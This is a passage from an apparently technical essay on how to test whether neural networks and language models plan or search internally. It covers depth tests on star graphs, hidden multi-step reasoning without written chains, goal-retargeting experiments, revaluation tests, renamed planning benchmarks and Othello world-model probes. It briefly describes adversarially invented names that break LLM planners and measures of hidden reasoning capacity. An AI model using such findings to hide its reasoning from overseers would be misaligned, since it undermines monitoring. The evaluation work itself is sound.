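| Qwen 3 8B | all | 3, 4, 5, 10 | none | not tested |
| Qwen 3 32B | all | all | 4, 5 | none |
| GPT-4o | all | all | 2, 3, 5, 10 | none |

In the table, the models either learned a task almost perfectly, with a skill score of at least 0.96, or failed to learn it, with a score of at most 0.08. The small transformer usually first learned to name any neighbour of the centre, which amounts to guessing. Then its accuracy either jumped to nearly 100% or stayed at chance while it memorised the training graphs.

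Graph size does not explain these failures. GPT-4o failed on a graph with two arms and depth six, which has 13 nodes, but solved one with ten arms and depth three, which has 31. The small transformer still failed at depth four when given 16 or 32 layers. In principle, depth four should be easy with that many layers, because *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) describes a construction in which each added layer doubles the look-ahead distance.

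Xu and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is discovering the method, not carrying it out. Models trained directly at depths six, seven or eight never beat guessing, yet Qwen 3 32B, trained only at depth five, beat guessing up to depth eight. All the Qwen models became almost perfect at depth 20 within about 20 training updates when they were trained to write out the path backwards from the goal. The researchers also trained the small transformer on written paths and gradually deleted the steps, after which it solved two-armed graphs of depth six without writing anything.

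The limit also depends on the training method. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) reports tests on star graphs with five arms of length five. Models trained to predict the next token stayed at about 20%, which is chance. Diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens in any order, reached nearly 100%, though in eight runs with different random seeds some succeeded and others stalled. Luck may also have affected the results of Xu and colleagues, because GPT-4o solved depth five with ten arms but not with four, which a strict limit on depth would hardly allow. Anyone training a network for such a test should repeat the run several times before reporting a limit.

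Beyond its training depth, Qwen 2.5 7B usually named a node on the correct arm but not the first one, and these cases made up 95% of its errors. Its accuracy was worse than guessing, although it had traced the path part of the way back. In the small transformer, attention on graphs with three or more arms also concentrated on the path from the goal to the centre. If a model succeeded by tracing backward, that would show look-ahead but not runtime search, whatever the depth.

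### The curve for GPT-5.4 and for later models

Xu and colleagues could not fine-tune OpenAI's GPT-5.4, so they prompted it instead, with its written reasoning turned off. Averaged over the numbers of arms, its skill was 0.96 at depth three, 0.86 at depth four, 0.46 at depth five and 0.19 at depth six. If each step had the same independent chance of error, a skill of 0.96 at depth three would imply 0.96², or 0.92, at depth six. Skill fell much faster than that, as it would if the model could do only a limited number of consecutive steps. A lookup table could not have produced the successes at shallow depths, because the labels were random.

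The reported limit is depth five without worked examples in the prompt and depth seven with three examples. These limits depend on a strict threshold. For each number of arms, the model was tested on only 100 graphs and had to score so high that random guessing would match it less than once in 100,000 attempts. At depth six without examples, GPT-5.4 missed the threshold every time. But its skill scores correspond to about 207 correct answers out of 500, while guessing would give about 138. That difference is more than seven standard deviations, so the model clearly had some ability at depth six. The full accuracy curve is therefore a better guide than the depth at which a researcher declares failure.

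Later models can carry out longer chains of hidden steps. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra nearly saturated a suite of tasks that allow no written reasoning, with much higher scores on tasks that need many consecutive steps. Rohan Subramani made up questions that chain several facts together and compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. To answer one of them, the model has to recall which inventor gave Belgrade's airport its name, count the letters in the surname and name the element with that atomic number. Astra was always right. Subramani then replaced "Belgrade" with a description of the city, and replaced parts of that description with further clues:

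| How the question identifies Belgrade | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| As the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm as Albert Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates that Astra's limit is about four or five steps and Sol's is two or three, but notes that the study was not systematic. Each version had only 20 or 50 attempts, so the difference between 70% and 62% could be chance. The questions also get longer, and some of the added facts are better known than others. Each step retrieves one fact, with no alternatives to compare, so the test measures how long a hidden chain can be, not whether the model searches.

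Astra reportedly passes its activations through the same layers more than once, and Subramani suspects that this explains much of the gain. Sebastian Raschka explains that reusing layers adds hidden computation before each token, just as adding ordinary layers does. A tester who counts such a model's layers will underestimate how many consecutive steps the model can take before answering, and will expect accuracy to fall at a shorter look-ahead than it does.

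## Giving the model a new goal

Making problems deeper shows how far ahead a network can work on its training task. Another test keeps the moves and layout the same and changes only the goal.

A search has one part that works out where actions lead and another that compares the results with a goal, so the first part still works when the goal changes. On the star graph whose arms end at 77 and 5, a network that follows both arms can handle either goal by changing only the final comparison. A habit combines the layout and the goal in one rule. If the graph and the goal never changed in training, a network could learn to answer 31 whenever it saw node 17, and it would still answer 31 when the goal was 5.

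*Retargetability* means that the same computation works toward a different goal when only the goal changes. A method can be retargetable without searching at runtime. For example, tracing back from the goal works for any goal on a star graph but never compares candidates.

### Should a trained search be retargetable?

*What's General-Purpose Search* (johnswentworth, 2022), by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, defines general-purpose search as a process that takes any goal from a wide range and returns a plan that achieves it. Wentworth gives two reasons to expect training to produce such a process. First, good search is recursive. To plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, a route finder looks for routes from Los Angeles to Sacramento, which is the same kind of problem with a different goal. Second, training tends to favour compact solutions, and one search that accepts many goals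 takes less space than many specialised ones.

The search would still need heuristics, but Wentworth argues that these depend mostly on the environment. In a maze, for example, we can estimate the distance to the exit by ignoring the walls and measuring in a straight line, and this estimate helps with any start and any exit. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, he proposes using this property to make AI safer. Researchers would find the search process inside a trained system and the system's internal concept of what the researchers want, then point the search at that concept.

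Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments that a network trained for one goal only ever has to search for that goal, so training should fill the search with heuristics specific to that goal, because they save computation. A second commenter gave the chess engine Stockfish as an example. If we asked it to maximise the largest number of pawns it ever has, its rules for judging who is winning would no longer help, and someone would have to recompute its tables of solved endgames. Wentworth answered that he was imagining a search that the rest of the system calls repeatedly with different subgoals, so the search would need to be flexible even if the system had one final goal. Shah accepted that a network could work this way but still expected trained systems to be more specialised.

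If Shah is right, a network could search and still fail when its goal changes. In the Rubik's Cube experiment, A* solved hardly any cubes without a learned distance estimate, so a tester who saw only that result might wrongly conclude that the system did not search. Failure on a new goal is therefore weaker evidence that a network doesn't search than success is that it doesn't rely on fixed habits.

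### Changing the rewards or the routes

Psychologists developed a version of this test for animals. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then feeds it until it no longer wants any. During the test the lever gives no food, so the rat can't learn anything new from pressing it. If the rat still presses less than before, it seems to be taking the outcome into account. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) reports that rats tend to adjust after moderate training but keep pressing after extensive training. Because the same animal can pass early in training and fail later, anyone testing a network should record how much training it had before the test.

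A *revaluation test* changes the rewards or the transitions after learning and checks whether choices adjust without new practice. Carvalho and colleagues give an example with six states, pictured here as rooms. Room 1 leads to room 3 and then to room 5, which pays $10. Room 2 leads to room 4 and then to room 6, which pays $1. A learner that can start in room 1 or room 2 soon learns to choose room 1.

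The experimenter then changes either the payments or the routes and lets the learner practise only from rooms 3 and 4. In *reward revaluation*, the payments swap, so room 5 pays $1 and room 6 pays $10. In *transition revaluation*, the payments stay the same but the routes swap, so room 3 leads to room 6 and room 4 to room 5. Either change makes room 2 the better start. The learner then chooses between rooms 1 and 2 again, without having visited either since the change.

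A learner with *cached values* stores one number for each room, the total reward it expects from there, which is 10 for room 1 and 1 for room 2. Practice starting in rooms 3 and 4 corrects the numbers for those rooms but not for the two starting rooms, so the learner still chooses room 1 after either change.

The *successor representation* stores how often the learner expects to visit each room in the future, with later visits usually counting for less. If M(s, s′) is the expected number of visits to room s′ after starting in room s, and R(s′) is the reward there, the value of starting in s is

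V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) · R(s′), summed over all rooms s′.

This example ignores the discount for later visits. After the first phase, M(1, 5) = 1 and M(1, 6) = 0, while M(2, 5) = 0 and M(2, 6) = 1. When the payments swap, the learner updates R, and the formula gives V(1) = 1 × 1 + 0 × 10 = 1 and V(2) = 0 × 1 + 1 × 10 = 10, so the learner correctly chooses room 2. When the routes cross, R stays the same, but the stored visits from rooms 1 and 2 are out of date. The formula still gives V(1) = 10 and V(2) = 1, so the learner chooses room 1 and gets $1.

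A planner stores single steps, such as "room 3 leads to room 6", and combines them into routes when it has to choose. It updates whichever steps or rewards changed, follows each route to its end, and chooses room 2 both times.

| Learner | Values of rooms 1 and 2 after the payments swap | Values after the routes cross |
|---|---|---|
| Cached values | 10 and 1 (wrong choice) | 10 and 1 (wrong choice) |
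| Successor representation | 1 and 10 (right choice) | 10 and 1 (wrong choice) |
| Planner | 1 and 10 (right choice) | 1 and 10 (right choice) |

Adapting to new rewards is therefore not enough to show that a network searches. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* explains that the simple learning rules that produce cached values can also produce choices that look planned, if those rules operate on stored predictions of future states. A probe could find these predictions in a network's activations, and they would count as look-ahead by the broad definition, even though the network would not be working out where its options lead.

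A third test, *policy revaluation*, puts a new reward somewhere the learner has learned not to go. Suppose room 4 has a second exit to room 7, which pays nothing, so the learner always takes the exit to room 6. Room 7 then starts to pay $30. A planner calculates that room 2 is now worth $30, but the successor representation still favours room 1 because its stored number of visits from room 2 to room 7 is about zero. This test changes only a reward, but a learner that passes ordinary reward revaluation can still fail it.

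### How people do on these tests

Carvalho and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which Momennejad and colleagues gave people the six-state task. People adjusted to both changes, but significantly better when the rewards changed than when the routes did. They also had more trouble with policy revaluation than with ordinary reward revaluation. People who only planned would do equally well on all of these, and people who relied only on a successor representation would fail when the routes changed. The experimenters concluded that people combine the two.

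*The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger online version with 520 people. Each environment had ten states. Participants had 24 learning trials from the first state, then nine trials that started further along, then five test trials from the first state without feedback. In a control condition, a new reward appeared that did not change the best route. The baseline group was 130 light drinkers looking for cash in a virtual apartment. They did well when rewards changed, but when the routes changed they switched no more often than in the control condition.

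Unlike the participants in 2017, this group did as well on policy revaluation as on ordinary reward revaluation. They may have stored the visits they would expect from wandering at random, rather than from following their preferred route. In the example with room 7, a person wandering at random takes each exit from room 4 half the time, so room 2 is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 30 = $15.50, more than room 1. A planner that learns about rewards faster than about routes could also produce these results. Musial and colleagues favour a mix of cached values and the successor representation because it fits the choices somewhat better, but they say the data cannot settle which explanation is right.

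A tester can largely avoid this ambiguity by first asking the learner to choose between the middle rooms, 3 and 4. If it chooses correctly there but then chooses wrongly between the starting rooms, 1 and 2, it has learned the change but hasn't applied it to the starting choice.

If the tester teaches a neural network the change by fine-tuning it on rooms 3 and 4, its answers about rooms 1 and 2 may also shift, because all the rooms share the same weights. Carvalho and colleagues describe a learner that passes transition revaluation in a similar way. It stores which rooms tend to occur together, so new experience in room 3 also updates its predictions for room 1, even though it never simulates the route. It is cleaner to introduce the change with the weights fixed. The tester can train a language model on the map and then state only the change in the prompt, or let an agent with memory discover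 the change within an episode.

### Three ways to change a network's goal

If a network takes its goal as an input, the tester can give it a new one. Success shows that the network can turn that goal into suitable actions without further training. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests a language-model agent, GPT-OSS-20B, in grid worlds. The agent's performance varied with the difficulty of the task and held up when irrelevant features changed. It could also handle several goals, including ones it had to reach before others, but objects that merely looked like goals biased its behaviour. These results show that the agent's actions depend on the goal, but a mixture of planning and a simple tendency to move toward certain objects could produce them too.

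An agent can head for a stated goal without looking ahead. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) examines an agent that learned to reach goals given in its input. When the experimenters moved its starting point closer to the goal, it went to the nearest region whose internal representation resembled the goal's, even when a shorter path led straight to the goal. It often made this detour even when it reached the goal. An agent can apply a rule such as "move to whatever looks most like the goal" to any goal without predicting the consequences of its actions. A tester can check for such a rule by using goals that the agent can reach only by first moving away from them.

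*Brief fine-tuning* is the natural choice when a network has no input for the goal, as with a chess network that always plays to win. The tester trains the network on the new goal and counts how many examples it needs. Fast learning shows that the network can reuse something, which could be a search, a heuristic or just its knowledge of the board.

In discussing Leela with Jenner, p.b. proposed fine-tuning the network on help-mates. In a help-mate, the pieces and legal moves are the same as in ordinary chess, but both players cooperate to get Black checkmated. A standard search program needs only a small change to solve these. On Black's turns, it must choose the move that is best for White instead of the worst. According to p.b., Leela should adapt much more easily if it had learned a general look-ahead algorithm than if it relied on many patterns that are useless in help-mates.

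p.b. acknowledged that the result of the proposed test would be hard to interpret. Jenner expected Leela to learn help-mates faster than a new network would, but mostly because of knowledge closer to pattern recognition than to search. Slow learning would not rule out search either, because Leela's training rewarded it for anticipating strong replies, so any internal search might rarely consider the cooperative moves that a help-mate needs.

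A better comparison would include a third network that knows how the pieces move but has never learned to choose strong moves. The tester would fine-tune all three on short help-mates and then give them longer ones. If Leela alone could solve the longer problems, neither knowledge of the rules nor patterns learned from the short help-mates would explain its success. Leela's other chess knowledge might still help, so the tester would have to check that the longer problems do not contain familiar mating patterns.

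The remaining option is to *edit the goal inside the network*. If the agent then heads for the new goal and still gets around obstacles, the edited activations control where it goes, and the rest of the network can work with different values. *Searching for Goals* recounts that Mini and colleagues (2023) found that a maze-solving agent internally represented a feature imperfectly correlated with the real goal, and that changing this representation altered the agent's behaviour. This shows that the representation affects the agent's choices, but it doesn't show how the agent finds its way. If a wall blocks the direct path to the edited goal, an agent that searches should still find a route, while one that simply moves towards the target would get stuck.

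Finding a goal in a model's activations does not guarantee that editing them will change its behavior. In the grid-world study of GPT-OSS-20B, a probe could read the goal's location from the activations, but simple activation patching did not reliably change what the model did. The information may be stored in several places, or the model may not use the copy that the probe reads. In Sokoban, researchers have changed an agent's plan while its goal stayed fixed, which does not test whether the agent can be given a new goal.

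An edit can also succeed because the program choosing it supplies the missing skill. *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (2026) freezes the robots' original network and trains a second network to edit its activations. The second network learns by trial and error in a simulator, with a different reward for each behaviour, and chooses new edits as the situation changes. This can be useful for controlling robots, but the second network may have learned how to achieve the new goal. A test of retargetability should use an edit that specifies only the new goal and does not depend on the obstacles along the way.

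### An attempt to retarget a Craftax agent

*Searching for Goals* tried both activation edits and fine-tuning on an agent in Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. Players gather resources, make tools and fight monsters to complete increasingly complex achievements. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million parameters, trained over a billion steps of play. The game seemed likely to encourage a general ability to plan, because many achievements depend on earlier ones.

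The experimenters first looked for the agent's current goal in its activations. Linear probes could predict its likely goals accurately, but so could probes that received only the raw observation, because the agent's surroundings and inventory often make the next sensible action obvious. When the experimenters used the probes' vectors to steer the agent, it did not pursue the chosen goals. They concluded that the agent does not appear to represent explicit goals internally, but their results rule out only representations that these linear probes could find and these edits could change.

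The second approach was to look for goals in the weights. The experimenters fine-tuned copies of the agent for 50 million steps, each with a different reward, such as a reward only for killing cows. They penalised changes to the weights to keep the differences small. They then copied the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights, or 0.01% to 1%, was enough for the original agent to match the fine-tuned copy's average score on the new goal over 1,000 episodes. This method produced agents that hunted cows, crafted torches or built bridges across water.

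These numbers show that a small set of weights can redirect the agent, but not that those weights store a goal that a search uses. Most of the new goals were tasks that the original game rewarded on first completion, so the agent already had reason to learn them. Fine-tuning might have strengthened an existing habit, such as attacking nearby cows, enough to override the others. Even the "brief" fine-tuning lasted 5% as long as the original training, which leaves time for some new learning.

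The experimenters favoured this interpretation. They found weights tied to particular goals, but no common set that they could redirect to any goal. They concluded that the agent has goal-dependent reflexes that are at least partly retargetable, but no retargetable ability to reason over long horizons. The claim about reflexes has good support, but the claim about reasoning is less certain because the agent might have a planning process that neither method could redirect. A more revealing test would reward something that the original game never rewarded and that takes a long chain of familiar steps. An agent that could reuse a planner should need far less practice on such a goal than one that has to build a new chain of habits.

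### A separate habit for each goal

A network trained on many goals may have learned a separate habit for each and may use the goal in the input to select one. Such a network would switch correctly between familiar goals without searching. A fixed map of 100 open squares has 9,900 pairs of different start and goal squares. With four possible directions, storing the best first move for each pair takes two bits. The full table takes 19,800 bits, or about 0.001% of the storage in a network with 100 million 16-bit parameters.

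Researchers usually keep some goals out of training, but a network may handle those goals by reusing what it learned for others. Carvalho and colleagues describe an experiment by Tomov and colleagues (2021) in which people practised tasks with the same routes but different rewards, then faced a new combination of rewards. People tended to choose whichever practised strategy did better on the new task, even when a different strategy would have been best.

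To detect this in a network, the tester can choose a goal for which no practised strategy is best. Suppose one route yields 10 units of food, another yields 10 units of coffee, and a third yields 7 of each. Training on "collect food" and "collect coffee" teaches the first two routes. If the new goal is to collect as much food and coffee in total as possible, each practised route scores 10 and the third scores 14. A planner should take the third route on its first attempt, whereas a network that reuses practised routes would take one of the first two.

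On a map, a network might treat an unfamiliar goal like the nearest familiar one. To check for this, the tester can put the new goal across a wall from a familiar one, so that the two squares are adjacent but the routes to them start in opposite directions. If the network starts the right way, it has not just reused the route to the familiar goal. It may still have learned general facts about this map, such as which squares connect to which, and stored estimates of how often it will visit each square could then replace much of the search.

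## Changing the structure or the wording of the problem

The tester can also keep the goal and change the rest of the problem. Renaming the parts or rearranging the text doesn't change the solution, so a network that works out consequences should keep its answer. Moving a wall, deleting an edge or altering a rule can change the solution, and if it does, the answer should change too. A network that relies on a surface heuristic tends to do the reverse, because new names may remove the feature it uses, while moving one wall usually leaves that feature in place.

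*Beyond Accuracy* (2020) adapted two kinds of software test to language-processing models. In an *invariance test*, an edit to the input should leave the answer the same, and in a *directional expectation test*, it should change the answer in a stated way. Testers need to use both, because a network that always gives the same answer passes every invariance test, and one that reacts to any edit may pass many directional tests.

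### One maze, changed both ways

In this maze, X is a wall, S is the start and G is the goal:

```
XXXXXXXXX
X...X...X
X.X.X.X.X
X.X.S.X.X
X.XXXXXXX
X...G...X
XXXXXXXXX
```

The network has to output the first step, left or right. The right corridor ends at a wall after seven steps, and the left corridor reaches the goal in twelve, so the correct answer is "left".

To change the wording, the tester prints walls as k, open squares as m, the start as w and the goal as z, and explains the new symbols in the prompt. The correct answer is still "left". To change the structure, the tester keeps the original symbols and moves one wall, so that the fifth line becomes XXXXXXX.X. This makes the left-hand corridor the dead end, so the correct answer becomes "right". The edited maze mirrors the original, so both require the same look-ahead, and the squares next to the start look the same in both. Unlike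 in transition revaluation, the network doesn't have to learn anything before it answers, because the input contains the whole new maze.

Suppose the network answered "left" on the original:

| With new symbols | With the wall moved | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Right | It connects the distant wall to the first step, in either notation |
| Left | Left | It has a fixed answer, or uses features that the wall doesn't affect |
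| Right | Right | It traces the corridors but misreads the new symbols, or it switches after any change |
| Right | Left | It relies on how the text looks, as a surface heuristic would |

A network that guesses produces each pattern a quarter of the time, so the test needs many mazes.

### Making the variants and checking them

Some edits look important but do not change the answer. *Logic-RL* (2025) gives a puzzle about two people, each either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight. Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. The only consistent solution is that Oliver is a knight and Zoey is a knave, whichever statement comes first. If Zoey instead says that at least one of them is a knight, both are knaves. This edit changes the answer to a question about Oliver but not to one about Zoey, so only the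 question about Oliver can serve as a directional test.

A program should therefore choose the edits. It can solve the original problem exactly, try every permitted edit, solve each edited problem, and keep only the edits that make all the old correct answers fail. It should also make sure that the original and edited problems require the same look-ahead depth. A useful control is an edit that doesn't change the correct answer, such as adding a wall inside a dead end. If the network changes its answer after such an edit, it is reacting to edits in general.

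A changed answer is hard to interpret without a solver to check it. *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (2026) shifted a king or pawn in 25 chess puzzles, and a language model's move changed in 96% of the variants. The paper tested only whether the model reacted to the board, so the figure doesn't show how many of the new moves were good.

When renaming, the tester has to give each old name its own new name, use it consistently and change nothing else. Planning problems usually have many valid solutions, so comparing the output with a stored plan would mark valid plans wrong. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) instead translated each action back into the original names and simulated the plan. A plan passed if the rules allowed every action when it came up and the goal held at the end.

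### Scoring the versions together

Average accuracy gives a network credit for half of the right behaviour. The first two networks below answer every original maze correctly from memory:

| Network | Original | New symbols | Wall moved | Average | All three right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes its answer | 100% | 100% | 0% | 67% | 0% |
| Changes its answer after any edit | 100% | 0% | 100% | 67% | 0% |
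| Guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Searches, with independent errors | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 86% |

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) recommended this kind of joint scoring over plain accuracy and built sets of small edits for ten language datasets. *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (2023) defines *consistency* as the share of bundles of related items that the network gets entirely right. A network's accuracy limits how high or low its consistency can be. At 80% accuracy on bundles of three, consistency is 40% if every error falls in a different bundle and 80% if the errors fall together.

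A more lenient score, which *Investigating a Benchmark for Training-set free Evaluation of Linguistic Capabilities* (2024) also uses, divides by the number of originals the network solved. This separates robustness from ability, but a network that solves only two problems out of 100 would score 100% if it also solved their variants. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024) instead uses a memorisation score, which multiplies accuracy on the originals by the share of solved puzzles that the network gets wrong after a small change. A network that solves 90% of the originals but fails on the changed versions of a third of those scores 30%. Despite its name, the score would also rise if the network failed because it misread the changed puzzles.

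### Planning problems in disguise

The best-known renamed problems come from *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022). In Blocksworld, a hand rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time, and it can lift only a block with nothing on top. A program generates random problems, a conventional planner solves them, and a validator checks the language model's plans. Mystery Blocksworld has the same rules, but picking up a block is called "attack", and a block on top of another "craves" it. A second version uses random strings as the names.

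The first results, now dated, come from *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024), which tested models on 600 problems with three to five blocks. Llama 3.1 405B solved 62.6% of the plain problems, but no ordinary language model reached 5% on the disguised ones. OpenAI's o1-preview, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, solved 97.8% of the plain problems, 52.8% of those disguised with misleading words and 37.3% of those disguised with random strings. The researchers also changed the structure of 100 plain problems by adding a condition that made the goal impossible. o1-preview identified only 27% of these as unsolvable and wrote a full plan, which was necessarily wrong, for 54%.

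In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) used much harder problems, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains and made a disguised copy of each task by replacing the names in it with random strings.

| Solver | Plain tasks solved, of 360 | Disguised tasks solved | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
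| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planner | 234 | 234 | 0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly matched the conventional planner even on renamed problems, so near-total failure on them is no longer typical of language models. However, the strongest models write out their reasoning, so their success doesn't show how much search a model can do in one forward pass.

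From the totals for each domain, we can work out only that Gemini 3.1 Pro's joint score, the number of tasks it solved in both versions, is between 148 and 227. Debnath and colleagues also give totals without joint scores. They renamed the vocabulary in 40 Blocksworld problems, and the number that Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model, solved fell from 27 to 16. If it lost 11 problems and gained none, a split that uneven would happen by chance alone about once in 1,000 times, compared with about one time in ten if it lost 24 and gained 13. A report should therefore give the number of problems lost and the number gained. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *PlanBench* page publishes item-level responses for 42 models or settings, so others could compute joint scores wherever the same model answered both versions.

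### Changing the rules

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) kept the method for solving each task but changed the conditions, for example by asking for addition in base 9. In the chess task, the model judged whether a four-move opening was legal after the knights and bishops had swapped starting squares. White can normally move a knight to f3 on the first move, but neither knight can reach f3 from its new square. A model could fail simply because it misunderstood the new condition, so the researchers also asked an easier question about where the knights and bishops start. GPT-4 and three other models of the time beat chance on most altered tasks but did consistently worse than under the usual conditions. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) changed the rules of planning problems by adding constraints, then disguised the altered problems by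 renaming their terms.

Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row, provides a similar test for chess networks. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) reports that the rating of a transformer with 9 million parameters fell from 2054 in standard chess to 1539 in Chess960. If the two ratings are comparable, the network would score about 5% against an opponent of its usual strength. Shuffling prevents the network from using memorised openings, but it also produces positions that the network has had less practice judging, which would weaken a search as well.

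The drop in performance also depends on the opponent. The chess transformer in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025), trained purely by imitation, still followed the rules in unfamiliar positions, but it adapted its strategy only partly and fell well behind search programs. Against people on Lichess, it played Chess960 nearly as well as ordinary chess, probably because its opponents couldn't use their memorised openings either.

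### What a failure can mean

Disguising a problem makes it harder to read as well as to recognise. A person who had to remember that "attack" means "pick up" would probably work more slowly and make more mistakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote much more reasoning on the disguised tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens.

The choice of names can have a large effect on its own. Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, gave the reasoning model QwQ-32B the same Blocksworld puzzles under 15 sets of names. It solved 96% of the puzzles with the original names and between 5% and 47% of the renamed ones. It did worst when the new names suggested reversible actions or another coherent activity, such as planting and harvesting. Adding random noise to the early-layer activations for the new names improved its accuracy, which suggests that the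 words' ordinary meanings had been interfering. The puzzles required the same look-ahead under every set of names, so the spread in scores can't measure an ability to look ahead.

Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, trained a small model to invent names that cause failures. On a task where an agent has to fetch a key and open a door, DeepSeek-R1's success rate fell from 83% to 73% with random words and to 14% with the invented names. In another setup, R1 had to state the task as an optimisation problem and write code to solve it, and the invented names cut its success rate from 98% to 3%. Ordinary code did the solving, so most of that drop probably came from R1 misstating the problem.

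Translating the names in a problem into their ordinary meanings can help distinguish trouble reading the problem from trouble planning. When Obadinma and Zhu asked R1 to work out the ordinary meaning of each name in a simpler navigation task, it got most of the meanings right and then solved most of the translated problems. But in 2024, GPT-4 solved only 10% of the Mystery Blocksworld problems even with the translation in the prompt. A failure that persists after translation is better evidence of weak planning, though the model may still be struggling to translate and plan at the same time.

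### What a pass can mean

A reworded problem is a much less useful test once a model has trained on it. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) describes training models with feedback from a solver and uses separate benchmarks to test for gains "beyond the PlanBench domains", which include Mystery Blocksworld. If a model trained this way scores highly on Mystery Blocksworld, the score may reflect familiarity with the rewording.

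Valmeekam and colleagues created a new version of Blocksworld for o1-preview, with random strings as names, in case the original disguised version had leaked into its training data. QwQ-32B later recognised a random-string version as Blocksworld and translated it directly. It used about 2,000 tokens of reasoning, compared with 15,000 to 20,000 under other names, which suggests that its training data included some form of the disguised task. Testers can draw new names for every problem and check the model's written reasoning for signs that it recognised the task.

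A model can still recognize a familiar problem by its structure after the names are changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently identified four of Corrêa and colleagues' eight domains even when random strings replaced the names. With the random strings, the number of tasks it solved fell from 104 to 97 in those four domains and from 141 to 134 in the four it never identified. The drop was the same in both groups, so recognition is unlikely to explain most of its success.

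Even when a model passes a test it has not seen in training, it may not be searching. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from scratch. This procedure works whatever names the problem uses, and it involves no comparison of alternative plans. A tester could block it with a new rule, such as a table with room for only three stacks, and use a planner to select problems that remain solvable. A model that relies on the old procedure would fail, even if it had been trained on every published renamed version of the problem.

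## Checking for a model of the board or the map

Behavioural tests leave the tester guessing what happens between problem and answer. Every search needs a representation of the current state and of how each action would change it, and a tester with access to the activations can look for one. On a star graph, a solver that follows an arm outward has to keep track of the node it has reached (the state) and where each edge leads (the transitions). A *world model* is an internal representation, used by the network, of both the state and the transitions.

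A world model makes search possible, but finding one in a network doesn't show that the network searches. Heuristics also need accurate facts about the position. For example, a chess player must know where the pieces stand to follow a rule such as "take any undefended piece".

### Othello from move lists alone

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. A move is legal only if the new disc traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves shows which squares are occupied, but working out which player's disc is on each one takes more computation.

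In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from such lists. Each of the 60 playable squares had its own token, and the network received no rules and no picture of the board. One copy learned from 20 million games of random legal moves and another from most of about 140,000 championship games. The first copy's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time and the second's 5.17%, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. A further copy was trained without any game that opened on C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time on games it had never seen, so its predictions could not have come from stored games.

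The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only take a weighted sum of the activations, were wrong on at least 20% of squares. Using small two-layer networks as probes reduced the error to 1.7%. On an untrained network, the same kind of probe was wrong on about 26% of squares, so being right on three-quarters of them is not evidence that a network has learned to represent the board.

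To test whether the network used this representation of the board, they changed the activations until the probe's output showed a different owner for one square. They then compared the network's most probable moves with the legal moves on the altered board, and counted each missing or illegal move as an error. The average was 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. On boards that no legal game could produce, the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59. Those boards can't have been in the training data, so this is strong evidence that the network computes legal moves from its representation of the board.

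The same kind of edit shows which squares affect a prediction. In the copy trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost always the ones that made the move legal. In the championship copy, many other squares mattered too, as we would expect from a network that imitates strong play. Either strategic heuristics or look-ahead would produce that pattern.

### "Mine" and "yours" instead of black and white

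The linear probes did poorly because of how the discs were labelled. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move. A black disc is "mine" on Black's turn and "yours" on White's, so a probe for "black" would have to reverse its reading at every move. Linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy with the new labels, compared with about 75% for colour. A failed probe may therefore mean only that its labels don't match the form in which the network represents the information.

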